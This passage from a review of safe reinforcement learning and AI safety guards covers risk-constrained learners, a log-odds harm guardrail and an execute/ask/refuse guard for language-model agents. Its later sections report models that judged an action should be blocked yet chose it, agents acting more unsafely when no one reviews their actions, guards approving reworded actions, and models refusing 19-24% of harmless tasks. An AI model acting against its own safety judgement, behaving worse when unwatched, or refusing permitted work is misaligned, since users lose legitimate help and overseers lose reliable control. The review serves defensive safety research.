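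An agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 points for reaching the goal. McCarthy and colleagues also added a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long route. WCSAC often took neither the short route nor the long one, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one. It could have avoided this loss of reward by taking the long route, which stayed within the cost limit and led to the goal.

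| Method | Training runs that found the long way, guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ORAC | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The learner with a limit on average cost always took the short route, as expected. ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 training runs and WCSAC in 9, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

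The gains were smaller on two robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. Each entry gives the reward, then the average cost of the worst runs that the limit covers.

| Task and limit | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, worst half | 33.8, cost 8.7 | 34.2, cost 8.9 |
| Reaching a goal, worst quarter | 32.1, cost 10.6 | 32.8, cost 10.0 |
| Pressing a button, worst half | 14.2, cost 11.9 | 13.9, cost 9.6 |
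| Pressing a button, worst quarter | 10.1, cost 11.4 | 11.2, cost 12.7 |

The differences in reward are all within the variation between training runs. The last difference is 1.1, with standard deviations above 3, although McCarthy and colleagues call it significant. The reward lost to caution varied more between tasks than between methods. ORAC with the strictest limit earned 7% less reward on the goal task and 23% less on the button task than a learner that limited only average cost.

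ORAC also needed careful tuning. On the button task with the looser limit, it met the limit with $\beta_C=1$ but not with 0.5 or 1.5, and with $\beta_R=4$ but not with 2 or 5. It met the limit with two or five cost critics but not with three or eight, which suggests that much of this variation is noise.

In CityLearn, a simulation of a building with occasional power cuts, the agent had to keep the temperature comfortable while drawing little power from the grid. The limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs was 720.

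| Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC closed about 15% of the reward gap between WCSAC and the less cautious learner while still meeting the limit. It also had about 7% fewer temperature violations than WCSAC during power cuts. The rest of the gap may be unavoidable, because the less cautious learner broke the limit.

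### What optimism costs during training

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe final policy. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) combined ORAC's exploration with their own critics and trained a simulated car on three driving tasks. The table shows how many times the car collided or left the road during 512,000 training steps.

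| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian learner without optimism | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| ORAC's exploration | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |

ORAC's exploration led to about twice as many unsafe events as the Lagrangian learner had, and its finished policy was still too cautious. In 2,000 test runs of the overtaking task, the policy had 97 collisions, half as many as the Lagrangian learner, but failed to reach the goal within a minute in 887 runs. Each method had only one training run per task, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

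Li and colleagues' own method, COX-Q, limits optimism by its predicted cost. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions that don't raise the optimistic cost or lower the optimistic return. It also shortens the shift if the full one would take the predicted average cost over the limit. For example, if the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the full shift would add 4, it makes half the shift. In the overtaking test, COX-Q had 99 collisions, about as many as with ORAC's exploration, but every run finished in time.

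COX-Q depends on accurate cost estimates. On navigation tasks with rare costs, its cost critics underestimated the cost early on, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. In driving, the limit allowed about one unsafe run in a thousand, but COX-Q collided or left the road in about 5% of its overtaking tests.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, which explores optimistically but uses pessimistic cost estimates to decide which actions to allow. It needs a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, SOOPER allows an action with an estimate of 2.5 but not one with an estimate of 3.5.

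SOOPER plans in a learned model, where a takeover ends the run and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's remaining return as reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. It also gets a bonus for actions where the model's predictions are uncertain. The data from these actions make the pessimistic estimates less extreme, so the safety check allows more actions.

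In another test, the real race car had to get past three tyres. SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of a cautious policy from a simulator, again without breaking the cost limit. The paper also proves that the average shortfall from the best safe policy approaches zero as the number of runs grows, and that with high probability every policy used in training satisfies the constraint. The proof requires a safe starting policy and a model whose uncertainty range always contains the true dynamics. The constraint limits the average cost rather than the probability of a violation.

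## Do these rules work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads a task and the results so far, then writes its next action as text. The action may be a message to a person or a tool call, which instructs another program to do something, such as delete a file. A guard can estimate the risk of a proposed action before that program runs it, much as a safety critic does for a robot. But the constraints, actions and labels are harder to define precisely than they are for a robot.

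For a language-model agent, the constraint is usually written as a sentence, and whether an action breaks it depends on context. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The shutdown is a nuisance if a video editor is running, but dangerous if the computer runs a monitor in an intensive care unit.

The delivery robot could check all three of its routes, but nobody can list every email a language-model agent could write, so a guard normally checks only the action the agent proposes. An agent that keeps rewording a rejected action causes the same selection effect as a robot that searches among many actions, because each new version is another chance for the guard to wrongly approve it. But the agent can usually refuse or ask a question, which is a better fallback than the robot had in the storm.

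A fall is also easier to label than a breach of privacy. Researchers often use other language models as judges, and in *AURA-Eval* the judges' verdict on whether an action was safe matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases. When all the judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label 97% of the time. Even that accuracy may be too low to measure rare violations. If the true violation rate is 1% and the judge mislabels 3% of safe actions and 3% of violations, the measured rate is about 4%.

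Learned estimators have a similar problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model of an earlier training method for reacting to trigger words instead of meaning. Such a model might overstate the risk of a question about how to kill a computer process.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data separate facts from claims, so most text enters as "this person wrote X" rather than as X. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, because such a reward could give the predictor goals of its own.

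The designer describes a harmful event. Before the system releases an output, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if it releases the output, $p_1$, with the probability if it withholds the output, $p_0$. It does this in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\max\{0,\;\text{logit}(p_1)-\text{logit}(p_0)\},\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The guardrail withholds the output if $\Delta$ is at or above a threshold $\alpha$. The 2024 harm bounds used a pessimistic theory, whereas this rule uses the predictor's single estimate, so its caution has to come from a low $\alpha$.

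The choice of scale matters a great deal.

| Harm probability if withheld | If released | Increase in probability | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A threshold of 0.8 allows all three outputs and a threshold of 0.6 blocks all three, although the third output adds 170 times as much harm probability as the first. When harm is unlikely, the rule works much like the ratio rule in Jansen and colleagues' shields. It is stricter in safe situations than in dangerous ones. A designer who wants to limit the number of harmful events would also need an absolute limit.

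The log-odds of zero are infinite, so the paper replaces any probability below a small number $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a rise from one in a billion to one in 20,000 would count as no increase.

The rule also assumes that withholding an output is safe. That may be false if someone has asked what to do about an overdose. Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis.

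### What does the Scientist AI theorem prove?

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the guarded system built on it raises the log-odds of harm, over its whole deployment, by more than a set limit. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

$R$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can raise a group's share. After training, the share in every group is therefore at most $CR$, so the overall share is too.

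The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the argument that $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper doesn't prove that they are, and neither number can be computed in practice. It argues that $C$ is small because training has no reward that favours dangerous predictors, and that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each miss had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the combined probability would be $10^{-20000}$.

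The paper offers that figure only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that the predictor's errors are independent. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation could miss all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the probability of missing them all could then be nearer 0.01. Such a broad error would probably raise the training loss, but that alone doesn't make $R$ small, because $R$ is the highest share at any level of loss.

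Even with a perfect predictor, a threshold on each output doesn't limit the total risk over a whole run. If 100 outputs each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the probability of harm would go from 0.001 to 0.13. The paper also assumes that the total stays within the limit, and leaves it to future designers to divide a risk budget among outputs.

The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or prompts written to fool the system. The paper states what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but it gives no algorithm for that step and leaves empirical tests to later work.

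### Safety Sentry

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built and tested a guard that chooses whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The guard is a small language model, with 4 billion parameters. It reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes about the user's preferences, then gives a probability to executing ($p_E$), asking ($p_A$) and refusing ($p_R$).

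1. If refusing has the highest probability, the guard refuses.
2. Otherwise it computes $q=p_E/(p_E+p_A)$.
3. It executes the action if $q$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and asks if not.

If the guard assigns probabilities of 0.6 to executing, 0.3 to asking and 0.1 to refusing, $q$ is 0.67, so it executes at $\tau=0.5$ and asks at $\tau=0.68$. An operator can change $\tau$ without retraining the model. But $\tau$ applies to the guard's confidence in a label, not to a probability of violation. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34, the guard would execute at $\tau=0.5$ despite the 0.34 probability of refusal.

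The data consist of 9,203 labelled steps, 1,436 of them kept for testing. Many come from agents working in real software, such as tools for code hosting, medical records and password storage, and the rest come from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

| Guard | Correct decisions | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask | Refused when it should |
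|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, $\tau=0.68$ | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Same model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Both error rates matter because a model that rarely asks at all, like DeepSeek-V3, will also rarely ask unnecessarily. Safety Sentry was trained on the researchers' labelling rules and the other models were not, which probably explains part of its lead. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau=0.68$ on the test set, though one chosen on separate data gave similar results.

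Safety Sentry's lead shrank on an email service excluded from its training. It made 85% of decisions correctly there, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%. The best threshold varied between services, from 0.38 for support tickets to 0.78 for passwords.

Like a robot's small risks, these errors accumulate. In a task with 20 steps that need the user's approval, the guard would execute at least one of them without asking in 64% of runs, if its errors were independent.

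### Adding uncertainty to risk

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, train vision-language models to ask a question before a dangerous step. In their example, a user shows the model a bleach and an acid cleaner and asks it to follow the labels. The user doesn't say whether they plan to mix the two, which would release chlorine gas. At each step of its reasoning, the model averages its uncertainty and its estimated risk, both between 0 and 1, and asks a question if the average reaches 0.65.

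Averaging danger and uncertainty gives a step a score of only 0.5 when the model is certain the step is dangerous, so the model doesn't ask. *SEVI*'s rule for robots avoids this by intervening when either quantity is high.

Cai and colleagues point out the problem themselves, because it affects their safety theorem. If a run has at most $m$ critical steps on average, the probability of an unsafe result is at most

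$$m(\xi+\delta)+\Pr(B),$$

where $\xi$ bounds the share of critical steps that the score misses, $\delta$ is the chance that a question fails to resolve the danger, and $B$ is the event that the model runs out of its three questions. The theorem guarantees $\xi=0$ only if the threshold is below 0.5, and it assumes that the risk estimate is within a known error at every step. In tests, the method nevertheless raised one model's average safety score from 76 to 83, compared with an earlier training method, and roughly halved unnecessary refusals.

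### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

A threshold works only if the agent follows it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choices of three open-weight language models matched their judgments in 60 scenarios where an action was possible but broke a stated policy. One model judged that the action should be blocked, yet ranked it above the alternatives, in 16 scenarios. The second did so in 35 and the third in all 60.

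A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states during judging could still distinguish forbidden from permitted actions when the models were choosing what to do, so the relevant information was still present. But when the researchers pushed those states towards "block", the choice of action shifted only 1% to 4% as much as it did under an equally large push aimed directly at the choice. Putting the word "BLOCK" in the prompt did have a strong effect.

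This is a reason to use an external guard, which can stop a tool call whatever the model prefers, rather than ask a model to criticise its own plans. But the test measured preferences among fixed options, and other models may connect the two more closely.

*AURA-Eval* covers a wider range, with 20 models and 1,249 situations built from 157 recorded tasks. In each situation, the model writes its next thought and action, and the judges decide whether it noticed the risk and whether it acted safely. Models that spelled out the consequences in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but when Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did this, about half of its actions were still unsafe. In the most common kind of unsafe action, the model didn't notice the risk and followed its instructions.

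Unsafe actions depended strongly on whether the agent had any safe way to do what the user asked.

| Models | Unsafe actions, safe way available | Unsafe actions, no safe way |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other general open-weight | 12–22% | 58–83% |

Shang and colleagues also found that 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe when no one could review an action before it took effect. A violation rate measured under supervision may therefore underestimate how often an agent violates constraints when working alone.

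### Why is the refusal rate a poor measure of safety?

An agent that refuses every request is safe but useless, and an agent can also act safely without refusing. When frontier models in *AURA-Eval* had no safe way to carry out a request, they most often proposed an alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but differed in how often they acted safely.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave two models a refusal tool and a prompt with an optional safety check, without further training.

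| Measure | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0%, 92% | 0%, 91% |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 0.31, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.06 |
| Harm score, harmful tasks not refused | 0.31, 0.67 | 0.11, 0.57 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0%, 19% | 0%, 24% |

Refusal rates alone don't show how much harm a model does. GPT-5's refusal rate rose by 91 percentage points, but its harm score fell by less than half, because it had done fairly little harm before. The harm score for the tasks that the models didn't refuse rose, probably because the models didn't recognise these tasks as harmful.

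Agarwal and colleagues also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning. Refusal was one of the available actions, and a language model supplied the reward by comparing pairs of runs. Training halved the harm score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09. Six repeats of that training gave scores from 0.03 to 0.15, so small differences between single training runs may just reflect variation between runs.

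### Training with chance and CVaR constraints

Further training can damage a language model's safety even when the new data look harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit this damage with a chance constraint. For each of 5,000 examples of safe answers, they measure how much the model's loss has risen since the further training began. The loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. A rise of 0.1 means the safe answer has become about 10% less likely.

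That share jumps whenever an example crosses the limit, so training can't follow its gradient. They replace each violation's count of 1 with

$$\max\{0,\;1+\beta(\Delta_i-0.1)\},$$

which is never lower than the true count. If the next update would break the constraint, the method makes the smallest change to the update that avoids this.

With their setting of $\beta=10$, the expression simplifies to $\max\{0,10\Delta_i\}$. The constraint then limits the average rise to 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that they can't offset damaged examples, and the chance constraint follows by Markov's inequality. This limit on the average can be much stricter than the chance constraint. If 0.5% of the examples had a rise of 1 and the rest didn't change, the average would already be at the limit.

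Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models, using training data that was half harmful, and report that it consistently beat earlier defences. The guarantee requires exact values, but training estimates them from small batches. The guarantee also concerns the likelihood of stored answers rather than the probability that an agent will cause harm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. A risk-averse version from 2024 maximises CVaR, the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, with that fraction fixed before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so a medical service could use the worst 5% and a story-writing service the worst half.

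In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each fraction, and the setting also worked for fractions between those used in training. But the method computes each prompt's CVaR and then averages over prompts, so good responses to a thousand ordinary prompts can still offset terrible responses to one.

A third approach tests the model after training, as Lu and Yi did with their battery policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model under a pessimistic cost limit, then runs a statistical safety test on it. The paper proves that the chance of returning an unsafe model is at most a level the user sets. A learned cost model determines what counts as unsafe, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the cost model fails to recognise.

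### Which guarantees carry over?

The mathematics doesn't depend on whether an action moves a robot or sends an email, but many of the conditions do.

| Guarantee | Main conditions | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | A limit on the risk of each step | Holds, but the limits on each step are usually unproven |
| Conformal thresholds and Learn-then-Test | Labelled cases from the same distribution as future ones | Usable for a fixed agent and stable tasks, but only as good as the labels |
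| Prinster and colleagues' combined policy | A policy with known acceptable risk, and exact weights | The model gives output probabilities, but a suitable safe policy may not exist |
| SQRL's theorem | An exact critic, and a safe action in every state | Refusing may supply the safe action, but the critic is not exact |
| Lu and Yi's certificates | Finite lists of states and actions, with samples for every pair | Conditions not met for open-ended text |
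| 2024 harm bounds | The true theory on the list, and exact posteriors | No known way to check or compute these for realistic tasks |

Held-out testing is the easiest to apply because it needs only a score and labels. Safety Sentry's guard executed 5% of the roughly 490 test steps that needed a question. With a threshold fixed in advance, that result would support a 95% upper confidence bound of about 7% on this error rate for similar steps labelled under the same rules. The bound would not cover a new service, a different agent or a user trying to fool the guard.
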